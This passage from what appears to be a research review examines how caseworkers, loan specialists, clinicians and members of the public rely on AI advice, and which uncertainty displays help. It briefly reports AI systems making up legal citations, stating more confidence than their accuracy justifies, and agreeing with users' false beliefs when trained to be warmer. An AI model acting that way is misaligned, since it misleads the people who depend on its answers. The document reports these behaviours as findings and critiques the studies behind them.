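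They attribute the gap to a lack of trust, but caseworkers agreed with better chatbots about as often as with worse ones. On average, they reported following about 70% of suggestions. Someone who rejects three suggestions in ten regardless of quality loses little with a poor chatbot, because many of the rejected suggestions are wrong, but with a perfect chatbot they reject a correct answer each time. The gap can therefore widen even if people trust a good chatbot as much as a bad one. It is unclear where the levelling-off begins, since only 17 caseworkers had chatbots in the middle range.

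Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (correlation 0.04). More than half of them had chatbots that were at least 96% accurate, which makes a strong correlation harder to find, but others had chatbots that were wrong nearly half the time. Caseworkers who thought highly of their chatbot scored better, but this isn't a sign of good judgement. Even the worst chatbot was slightly more accurate than the average unaided caseworker, so following any of them more often tended to raise scores. Years of experience made little difference to scores.

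The experiment probably overstates how misleading an ordinary wrong answer would be, because experts had chosen the most plausible errors and caseworkers couldn't consult the rules. About 37% of the caseworkers also failed an attention check, although their accuracy wasn't significantly lower. But the test was easier than real work in other ways, because caseworkers didn't have to write a prompt and the right answer was always among the options. On 89 of the questions, Nava's chatbot scored 85% when the questions were multiple-choice and 76% when they were open-ended.

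### Chatbots in caseworkers' daily work

Caseworkers in the experiment saw a suggestion with every question, whereas at work they have to choose to ask for one. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used it, averaging 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. There were some signs that the chatbot made the work less stressful and the rules easier to learn, but the sample was too small to be sure.

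The project's headline result, that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, comes from the experiment, not the pilot. The 40% is a relative gain: accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points from a base of 49% when caseworkers saw suggestions. Many of those suggestions came from simulated chatbots that were more accurate than the real one. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the project, also says the chatbot reduced learning costs, but the project's own account calls that result inconclusive.

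Nava PBC lists several reasons why caseworkers didn't use the chatbot. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed, some felt they already knew the answer, and some preferred official websites. Others feared that its rules were out of date and wanted to see when each answer had last been updated. Skipping the chatbot for a familiar question may be sensible, given how much wrong suggestions hurt on easy questions, but caseworkers who skip it for an unfamiliar rule lose the help that was most valuable in the experiment.

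In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight adjudicators of unemployment claims in Colorado worked on past claims, alternating between weeks with an LLM and weeks without it. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, adjudicators send both sides further questions. The LLM suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the adjudicators could edit. Agency reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing which had involved the LLM.

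The LLM made no measurable difference to average quality. It saved four seconds per claim, which could be due to chance. All eight adjudicators still called it useful, and half thought it saved time. The reviewers preferred the LLM's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, but they also preferred the questions the adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the original ones. The adjudicators may have been more skilled than their colleagues, or may have taken more care because someone was studying them.

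Magesh and colleagues found little evidence of either overreliance or underreliance. The adjudicators sent 22% of the LLM's drafts unedited and almost entirely rewrote only 1%, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the originals. These figures show that adjudicators were involved, but not that they detected errors. An unedited draft may have been good, or the adjudicator may not have read it closely. The researchers could only tell which by knowing which drafts contained errors. The trial also didn't follow cases beyond the questions, so it doesn't show whether anyone received or lost benefits because of the LLM.

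### Applicants who ask a chatbot themselves

Members of the public can also consult an LLM about government. People applying for food assistance have something personal at stake, unlike the participants in the flood-barrier experiment. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten SNAP applicants who had all been rejected at least once. The applicants read a mock rejection letter, then asked questions of a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had given a state's policy manual.

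Jo and colleagues divided trust into three parts: competence (whether the system gets things right), integrity (whether it is honest and handles data properly) and benevolence (whether it is on the applicant's side). Average ratings were close to 4 out of 5 for all three, but views in the interviews varied more. One applicant feared that AI would be quicker than a person to deny claims and suspect fraud. Another expected it to be more neutral than a caseworker who, he said, had put false income figures in his file. Some would have trusted a chatbot more if a university or food bank ran it, while others looked for a government web address.

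Five of the ten participants accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them, even though the researchers had stressed that it could be wrong. Jo and colleagues suggest that this may be overtrust. They don't say whether those answers were wrong, so it isn't necessarily overreliance. Other participants said they would look for an official website or phone the SNAP office to confirm.

Many applicants hoped to avoid phoning the office. They described hours on hold and emails that went unanswered for days or weeks, and one liked the chatbot because it would spare her the wait. The people with the most reason to ask a chatbot may therefore be those who find it hardest to check its answer, whereas a caseworker can at least ask a colleague.

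Some applicants also felt less ashamed with a chatbot than with a caseworker and thought they would speak more freely. Others feared losing a person who would listen to them and take their side, and Jo and colleagues call for "empathy-first" LLMs to ease that loss. But experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest that training a model to be warmer can also make it more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. An applicant who wrongly believes that a cash gift from a relative doesn't count as income needs a chatbot that will correct them.

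Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are. The applicants came from an online forum, nine of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and no real claim depended on the answers.

### Child-welfare staff and faulty scores

Before LLMs, public agencies mostly used AI to produce scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how staff responded to real errors caused by a technical fault in one such system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases, criminal history and use of public services. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, a worker who decides not to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

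For a time, the system wrongly read some records as zero, so some families' scores were wrong. Most scores were still correct or close to correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Workers who ignored the scores and judged every case from the records would also have departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones. But the workers' decisions changed noticeably after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring the scores entirely. The study is observational, and it counts a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the correct data, whether or not the child was in fact at risk.

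Unlike the SNAP caseworkers, the hotline workers had other evidence about the same case. They had heard the caller's account and could open the records behind the score. If the system had missed a child's earlier removal from home, a worker could still read about it and decide to investigate without realising that the score was faulty. The SNAP caseworkers could check a well-written suggestion only against their memory of the rules. Hotline workers could lose some of their advantage if they read an LLM's summary of the family's records instead of the records themselves. Neither the Los Angeles nor the Colorado study tested that.

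### Advice that fits a stereotype

Staff can use their discretion to correct a faulty recommendation, but they can also use it selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as a lack of evidence for automation bias. However, the comparison doesn't test whether people check a machine's output, because they may accept advice from either source too easily.

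The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. This effect was about as strong with human advice as with algorithmic advice, so the algorithm neither created nor prevented the bias.

The participants in those two experiments were ordinary citizens. A third experiment, with civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

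Evidence from real decisions is also mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the child-welfare tool neither significantly reduced nor increased racial disparities. They also describe research showing that American judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in imprisonment after courts introduced the scores.

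People can also follow advice selectively when no ethnic stereotype is involved. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive-policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations had no effect on their trust. An officer with good instincts might therefore resist a faulty recommendation, but a prejudiced officer would accept only advice that agreed with the prejudice.

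The LLM studies provide little evidence on this. Gosciak and colleagues varied the age and sex of the fictional clients and found no significant effect on caseworkers' accuracy, but they didn't vary ethnicity. The caseworkers also answered questions about what the rules were, which leaves less room for prejudice than judging whether a claimant is telling the truth.

### The duty of human oversight in European law

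Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the tendency to rely on such output automatically or too much. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

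The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. It also lists systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A charity's chatbot that explains the rules to an adviser may fall outside this list, even though its mistakes can stop someone from applying.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

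Article 14 mentions overreliance but not underreliance, and a warning about overreliance can worsen underreliance. Suppose a caseworker answers 100 questions like the 35 in the SNAP experiment, with help from a chatbot that is right on 80. At the accuracy rates Gosciak and colleagues found, the caseworker would get about 62 right, compared with 38 without the chatbot. A warning that halved the influence of every suggestion, right or wrong, would lower the total to about 50. Awareness of automation bias would help only if it led the caseworker to doubt the 20 wrong suggestions more than the 80 right ones, which would require some way to check the relevant rule.

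## Other ways to show uncertainty

Unlike a general warning about AI, a display that varies from case to case could show users which advice to doubt. Percentages and verbal hedges do this imperfectly, so researchers have also tested simpler scores, colours, lists of possible answers, and systems that withhold doubtful answers.

### Above or below a threshold

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether loan specialists decide better when they see less information. The 149 participants were American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years of experience. After a practice round, each judged 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit. They earned $0.10 each time they approved a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or refused one that the borrower hadn't.

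Each specialist worked on ten applications in each of five conditions. One condition had no AI. In another, specialists saw the AI's estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three, they saw only whether that estimate was above or below a threshold.

| What specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Full probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
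| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% threshold did 4 percentage points better than the full probability and 6 points better than no AI. Based on the paper's standard errors, the 4-point gain could be from about 1 to 7 points. The full probability was not reliably better than no AI. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 82% of the time, so even with the best display, people gained much less from the AI than they could have.

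Hiding information could help, though that seems odd. Suppose a system gives 100 applicants a 55% chance of repaying and another 100 a 95% chance, and both figures are accurate. A loan officer puts every applicant's chance at 40%, averages that with the AI's figure and approves anyone above 50%. The first group averages 47.5% and the second 67.5%, so the officer refuses the first and approves the second. These decisions are right for the 45 applicants in the first group who would not repay and the 95 in the second who would, or 140 in total.

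Now suppose the officer learns only that all 200 applicants are above 50%, and knows that 75% of applicants with this message repay. Averaging 75% with 40% gives 57.5%, so the officer approves everyone and is right 55 + 95 = 150 times. Grouping the marginal applicants with the strong ones raises the officer's estimate for the marginal ones, which offsets the officer's habit of giving the AI too little weight.

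The simplified message works only if the officer has no useful information that the AI lacks. Dreyfuss and Hoong ensured this by giving their AI every detail that the specialists saw, and the specialists' own impressions didn't improve predictions of repayment beyond the AI's score. Suppose instead that the officer has heard that the 100 marginal applicants are about to lose their jobs, and only 35 of them will repay. With full scores, the officer refuses them and gets 65 + 95 = 160 decisions right. With the simplified message, the officer approves them and gets 35 + 95 = 130 right. The Chinese loan officers who questioned borrowers about suppliers and lawsuits were closer to this case.

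A "yes" also looks the same whether the score is 51% or 99%. The display therefore makes people follow a good system more often without helping them spot its errors. In the experiment, most of the benefit came from approving creditworthy applicants whom the specialists would otherwise have refused.

The threshold has to fit the costs of each mistake. If a repaid loan earns G and a default loses L, a lender that relies on the score alone should approve when

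p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

where p is the probability of repayment. The experiment paid the same for both kinds of correct decision, which gives 50%. A lender that earns £1,000 on a good loan and loses £4,000 on a bad one needs 80%. If its staff saw "above 50%" and took that as a reason to approve, they would accept applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, on whom the lender would lose £1,000 each on average.

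Specialists were not especially good at choosing a display for themselves. When offered a choice, 69 chose the full probability, 45 chose a yes-or-no message and 35 chose no AI. Many said they would want a threshold above 50%, although the 70% threshold had the worst results. Simplifying the scores also does not help in every setting. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which online participants checking facts did no better with simplified scores than with full ones.

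People also differed in how much weight they gave the AI, which suggests setting a threshold for each person. Dreyfuss and Hoong used past decisions to predict how well each specialist would do with each of the three thresholds. In a simulation, they moved 45% of the specialists away from the 50% threshold, mostly to 70%, and predicted a further gain of 2.5 points. The simulation was based on only ten decisions per person under each condition.

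Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered an experiment to test this with 200 to 300 loan staff, half of whom would get personal thresholds. The registry entry, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, was last updated in May 2025. It lists the experiment as ongoing and contains no results, so the 2.5 points are still a prediction.

### Traffic lights on medical advice

The loan specialists followed a good system too little, whereas the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that physicians follow flawed LLM advice too much. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests a display designed to reduce this overreliance.

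Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half were assigned to see only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

The registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, explains the colours. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the light:

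| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few results where a warning display improved the work of professionals who had received deliberately wrong LLM advice.

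The abstract gives a single difference and doesn't say whether it covers all six cases or only the three with errors. A light that made physicians doubt all the advice would help in the flawed cases and hurt in the sound ones. If the figure covers all six, any such harm was smaller than the benefit. If it covers only the three with errors, the light's effect when the advice was sound is unknown.

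The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. ChatGPT's test accuracy is the same for every case, so only the rating and the light could have helped the physicians spot flawed recommendations, and only if the rating and light were usually lower for those recommendations.

They might not do this as well in ordinary use. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the three models rate a wrong recommendation at 80%, 85% and 90%, the average is 85% and the light is orange. This is a realistic problem because LLMs often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for the raters to catch, because the models didn't make those errors themselves. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, a rater built on the same model may well repeat it, and so may the other two if they learned from similar text.

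### Withholding doubtful predictions

If a system marks a wrong diagnosis with a red light, the clinician still sees the diagnosis. A system could instead hide its uncertain predictions and leave those decisions to the clinician, which researchers call selective prediction. Developers have often estimated the benefits with simulations that assume that, when a prediction is hidden, clinicians decide exactly as they would without the AI.

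Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (a chronic lung disease) was contributing to it. They then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

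Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with an AI. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, and the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. The researchers had chosen 28 of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold, and on average only 10% of those were right. The table covers clinicians' diagnoses for only these 28 predictions.

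| Diagnoses | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions removed most of the damage to accuracy, but clinicians missed more cases and made fewer false diagnoses than they had alone. At these rates, among 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, clinicians alone would miss 39 cases and wrongly diagnose 27 patients, a total of 66 errors. With the predictions withheld, they would miss 46 and wrongly diagnose 21, a total of 67.

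In relative terms, missed diagnoses rose by 18%, which could be due to chance, and missed treatments rose by 35%, which was statistically significant. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the condition. For example, an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does less harm than untreated pneumonia.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The British mammogram readers seem to have made a similar inference when the AI didn't mark a cancer. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn clinicians' attention to the other conditions. Clinicians also rated cases with withheld predictions as slightly harder than cases without AI (1.27 versus 1.17 on a four-point scale).

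Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training than physicians, seemed to react more strongly to the AI. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 21 points, compared with 6 points for physicians. Withholding the predictions restored 15 points for the first group and 4 for physicians. The study was too small to test the difference between the two groups.

A working system would probably do less well. The researchers chose the 28 by looking at the correct answers, but a working system would have to rely on signs such as a low confidence score, so it would show some high-confidence mistakes and hide some useful predictions. The cases without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference from that baseline.

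### Prediction sets

When two diagnoses are both plausible, a system can show both as a prediction set, which is a list of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 90% of the time. A longer list means the system is more uncertain. If there are twenty possible diagnoses, "melanoma or harmless mole" shows a dermatologist more clearly than "55% melanoma" which ones to tell apart.

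The usual method is conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives each answer a score:

1. Collect *n* cases with known answers that the model didn't see in training.
2. For each case, take the probability the model gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the model was badly off.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
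4. For a new case, list every answer with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

Suppose a clinic has nine such cases and accepts a miss rate of 20%. The results, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *q* is the eighth result, 0.60, and the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 40%. If the model gives a new patient 48% for melanoma, 42% for a harmless mole and 10% for a wart, the set contains melanoma and harmless mole. If it gives another patient 90% for melanoma, the set contains only melanoma.

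If the new patient resembles the nine earlier ones, the new patient's result is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions when all ten results are ranked together. In eight of those positions it is no higher than *q*, so the right answer is on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists.

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hold overall but fail for one group. Suppose a clinic's sets contain the right answer for 84 of 90 patients with common conditions and 6 of 10 with a rare cancer. The overall rate is the promised 90%, but the rate for patients with the cancer is only 60%. The guarantee also no longer holds if images of new patients differ from the earlier ones, for example because the clinic has bought a different camera.

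Experiments with people have had mixed results. In a randomised trial published in 2024 by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues, participants classified images and text more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. Unlike a fixed-length list, a conformal set varies in length, which shows people which cases are difficult.

Dongping Zhang and colleagues, also in 2024, compared prediction sets with the AI's single best answer and with a fixed number of top answers. For easy images, participants with prediction sets did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. Prediction sets, especially short ones, had some advantage for images unlike those the model had learned from. But for such images, the sets are no longer guaranteed to include the correct answer at the stated rate.

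It also matters whether users may choose an answer outside the set. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez tested this with 2,751 participants who labelled images. Participants did better when they had to choose from the set, so most of the answers chosen from outside it must have been wrong. In a hospital, the same rule would prevent doctors from giving the right diagnosis whenever the set left it out, and few could accept responsibility for a decision on those terms.

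All three experiments used everyday material, so they don't show how specialists would use a set of diagnoses. The method also adds little to a yes-or-no decision on a loan or benefit claim, because the only set with more than one answer is "approve or refuse", which amounts to making no recommendation.

### Highlighting doubtful words

A long answer from an LLM can be mostly right but contain one wrong number. Highlighting can mark the doubtful part, whereas a single confidence score applies to the whole answer. For example, if "£1,500" is highlighted in a sentence about the income limit, a caseworker knows to check that figure.

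In 2023, Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues tested colour-coded answers with people who used an LLM to research and compare products. People who saw answers coloured according to the model's confidence spotted wrong information substantially more often than those who saw plain text, and made more accurate decisions. The task suited the method because a wrong figure about a product appears in one place and is easy to look up.

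Whether highlighting helps depends on which parts of the AI's output are highlighted. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers code written by an AI. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability was no better than no highlighting. When the highlights instead marked the tokens that a separate model expected programmers to change, programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits.

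Because token probabilities depend partly on wording, highlights based on them can mark a harmless choice between two synonyms and miss an outdated income limit. The caseworker might then assume that somebody had checked the unhighlighted figure. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, token-level cues made people agree with the AI more, which suggests that this is a real risk.

### Frequencies in place of percentages

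Percentages are easy to misinterpret when a decision combines several of them. Suppose 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent, and a system flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 5% of the honest ones. Only about 15% of flagged claims would be fraudulent, but many people would guess that a flagged claim is very probably fraudulent.

The same facts are clearer as counts. Of 1,000 claims, 10 are fraudulent and the system flags 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 honest claims. So only 9 of about 59 flagged claims, or 15%, are fraudulent. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined earlier experiments on such problems and found that about 4% of people solved them with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, about three quarters of people got the wrong answer.

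Rewriting "90% confident" as "of 100 cases like this one, the system is right about 90 times" may help people because it explains what the percentage refers to and points to the ten or so failures. Shiye Cao, Anqi Liu and Chien-Ming Huang tested this in 2024 with a skin-cancer screening task. Showing people calibrated uncertainty was not enough to make them adjust their reliance on the system, but presenting it as a frequency was. The frequency format also made them less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their first answer.

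Frequencies can mislead too. "Nine in ten" is no more accurate than "90%" if the system is badly calibrated, and it may sound more like a record of past cases than a number an LLM generated. The phrase "cases like this one" also implies a comparison that the developer may never have made.

### Explaining why a system is unsure

The displays above show how uncertain a system is, and sometimes where, but not why. A skin-image system might be 60% confident because the photograph is blurred, because its training data included few patients with similar skin, or because the mole has features of two conditions. The doctor should take another photograph in the first case, ignore the system in the second and order a biopsy in the third.

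*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, includes a method for explaining uncertainty in automated fact-checking. The method looks for passages that agree or conflict with each other or with the claim, then has an LLM describe how they affect its confidence. For a benefit claim, the explanation might cite a payslip showing £1,450 a month and a bank statement showing £1,900. The caseworker could then ask the claimant about the difference, which a statement like "I'm 60% sure" wouldn't have prompted.

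In the paper on which that chapter is based, Sun, Greta Warren and colleagues report that people rated these explanations as more helpful and informative than ones from an LLM that had simply been asked to explain its uncertainty. These ratings of the text don't show that anyone made better decisions. Medical students also did worse with well-explained wrong diagnoses, so explanations of uncertainty that sound helpful should be tested for their effect on decisions, like any other explanation.

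The thesis separates three qualities that such a test would have to cover. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and useful if it helps people achieve their goals. An explanation of uncertainty could be plausible without being faithful. For example, an LLM's explanation might cite a conflict between two documents when its confidence was low because the form had an unfamiliar layout. The caseworker would then spend time reconciling the documents and still not know whether the model had read the form correctly.

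## Showing sources and prompting people to check

A caseworker who reads that a payslip and a bank statement don't match can look at both. Links to sources let the caseworker check an LLM's factual claims in the same way, but they help only if the linked page supports the claim and the caseworker opens it.

A link looks the same whether or not the page supports the claim. If an LLM states that the income limit for a benefit is £1,500 and links to a government website, the page might confirm the figure, describe a different benefit, or give a limit of £1,400. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) cites research in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations failed to support its answers. Sometimes the source doesn't exist. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) mentions the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court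 sanctioned lawyers for submitting legal precedents that an AI system had made up.

### How an unopened citation raises trust

A citation can reassure people who never read it. It suggests that someone else has confirmed the answer and that the system is transparent. Like the source labels on credit data in the FCA's experiment, it also shows people where they could check, which may reassure them almost as much as checking would.

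In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online to each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed its web address only when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, while others got random ones taken from other people's questions.

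Trust averaged 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is thin. The published regression implies that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13, and the paper doesn't test whether the smaller figure differs from zero. The gap between these figures is also odd, because participants had to use the mouse to tell relevant citations from random ones, and they used it on only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Part of the gap probably comes from chance differences between the groups.

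Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked than to those they didn't. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. An irrelevant web address could also have caused the doubt. These ratings don't measure participants' decisions.

### Real sources beside wrong answers

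Sunnie Kim, who led the experiment on "I'm not sure, but", later tested how sources affect decisions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional LLM called "Theta", which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The researchers let participants open the links but told them not to search elsewhere.

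| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Few of the displays tested in other studies have had both effects.

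Sources alone led to the most correct answers overall (53%), compared with 51% for sources with an explanation. But if people reacted the same way to an LLM that was right more than about 57% of the time, sources with an explanation would lead to more correct answers than sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. The next table shows how often people answered correctly.

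| Use of sources | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still got the question wrong 63% of the time, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may have skimmed the page or picked the least useful of the three links. People who open sources may be more careful in general, so the table probably overstates the benefit of opening one.

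People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Suppose an LLM answers about 80 of 100 questions correctly and opening a source improves accuracy by as much as the table suggests. Opening sources for all 100 would take about 103 extra minutes and produce eight more correct answers, or one for every 13 minutes of checking. That is worth the time if a mistake would make a family lose its benefits for a month, but not if the question is trivia.

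But links to sources also raised people's confidence in their final answer when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

For three of the 12 questions, Theta's explanation of the wrong answer contradicted itself. One explanation put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The comparison rests on only three questions. Most people still missed or ignored the contradictions, which they could have spotted without outside knowledge.

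### A hedge beside an unrelated source

A hedge might prompt people who rarely open sources to check them. Sohn and colleagues tested this in a pilot study with six people, who answered obscure trivia questions with help from ChatGPT. Half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and every answer had a button that opened either a source supporting it or an unrelated page.

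Participants checked the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. The effect on what they accepted is much less clear:

| Source | Accepted without a hedge | Accepted with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the answer | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Unrelated | 60.0% | 50.0% |

With the hedge, acceptance fell by six decisions out of 60 when the source didn't match and by four out of 60 when it did. The paper's abstract presents the hedge as lowering acceptance in the first case and having little effect in the second, but a difference of two decisions among six people can't support the claim that hedges discourage only badly sourced answers.

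After opening a source, participants accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Many of the rejected answers may have been right, since an unrelated source doesn't make an answer false, so the gap may not reflect good judgement. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If they are simple shares of all decisions, participants who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, though they had no obvious way to tell the two apart. The study is best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

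### What people question in real conversations

In experiments, participants who are given a question and a source button know that researchers are watching. Biswas and Lin instead studied 98,007 real conversations with LLMs that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. They paired each answer with the user's next message and kept the 368,644 pairs in which the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Another LLM then sorted the replies, counting "What is your source?" as checking, "The notice says Monday" as challenging, and carrying on without comment as accepting.

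Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these replies, but the questioning was concentrated in some conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned over 70% of them. These sceptical conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), perhaps because users can easily tell when a technical fix has failed.

Several features of an answer made users more likely to question it. For each feature, the table shows how much more common each reaction was, relative to accepting the answer, than when the feature was absent.

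| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | +10% | +4% |
| Suggested verifying the answer | +23% | +24% |
| Contained a web address | +73% | +86% |
| Declined part of the request | +83% | +109% |

These are correlations, so web addresses may help users find mistakes, or LLMs may include them more often when a topic is already in dispute. The figures for web addresses also come from a statistical model that adjusted less precisely for which LLM was answering. Together, the features predicted users' reactions only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.55). The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation predicted them a little better (0.59).

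About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is probably too high, because a reviewer found that only two thirds of a small sample of detected appeals were genuine. The 1.3% may be too low, because the released records sometimes lack sources that the user could see. In Perplexity's records, about 40% of the answers that seemed to cite something had no source left. Still, phrases like "according to official guidance" seem to be far more common than links, and they give a caseworker no source to open.

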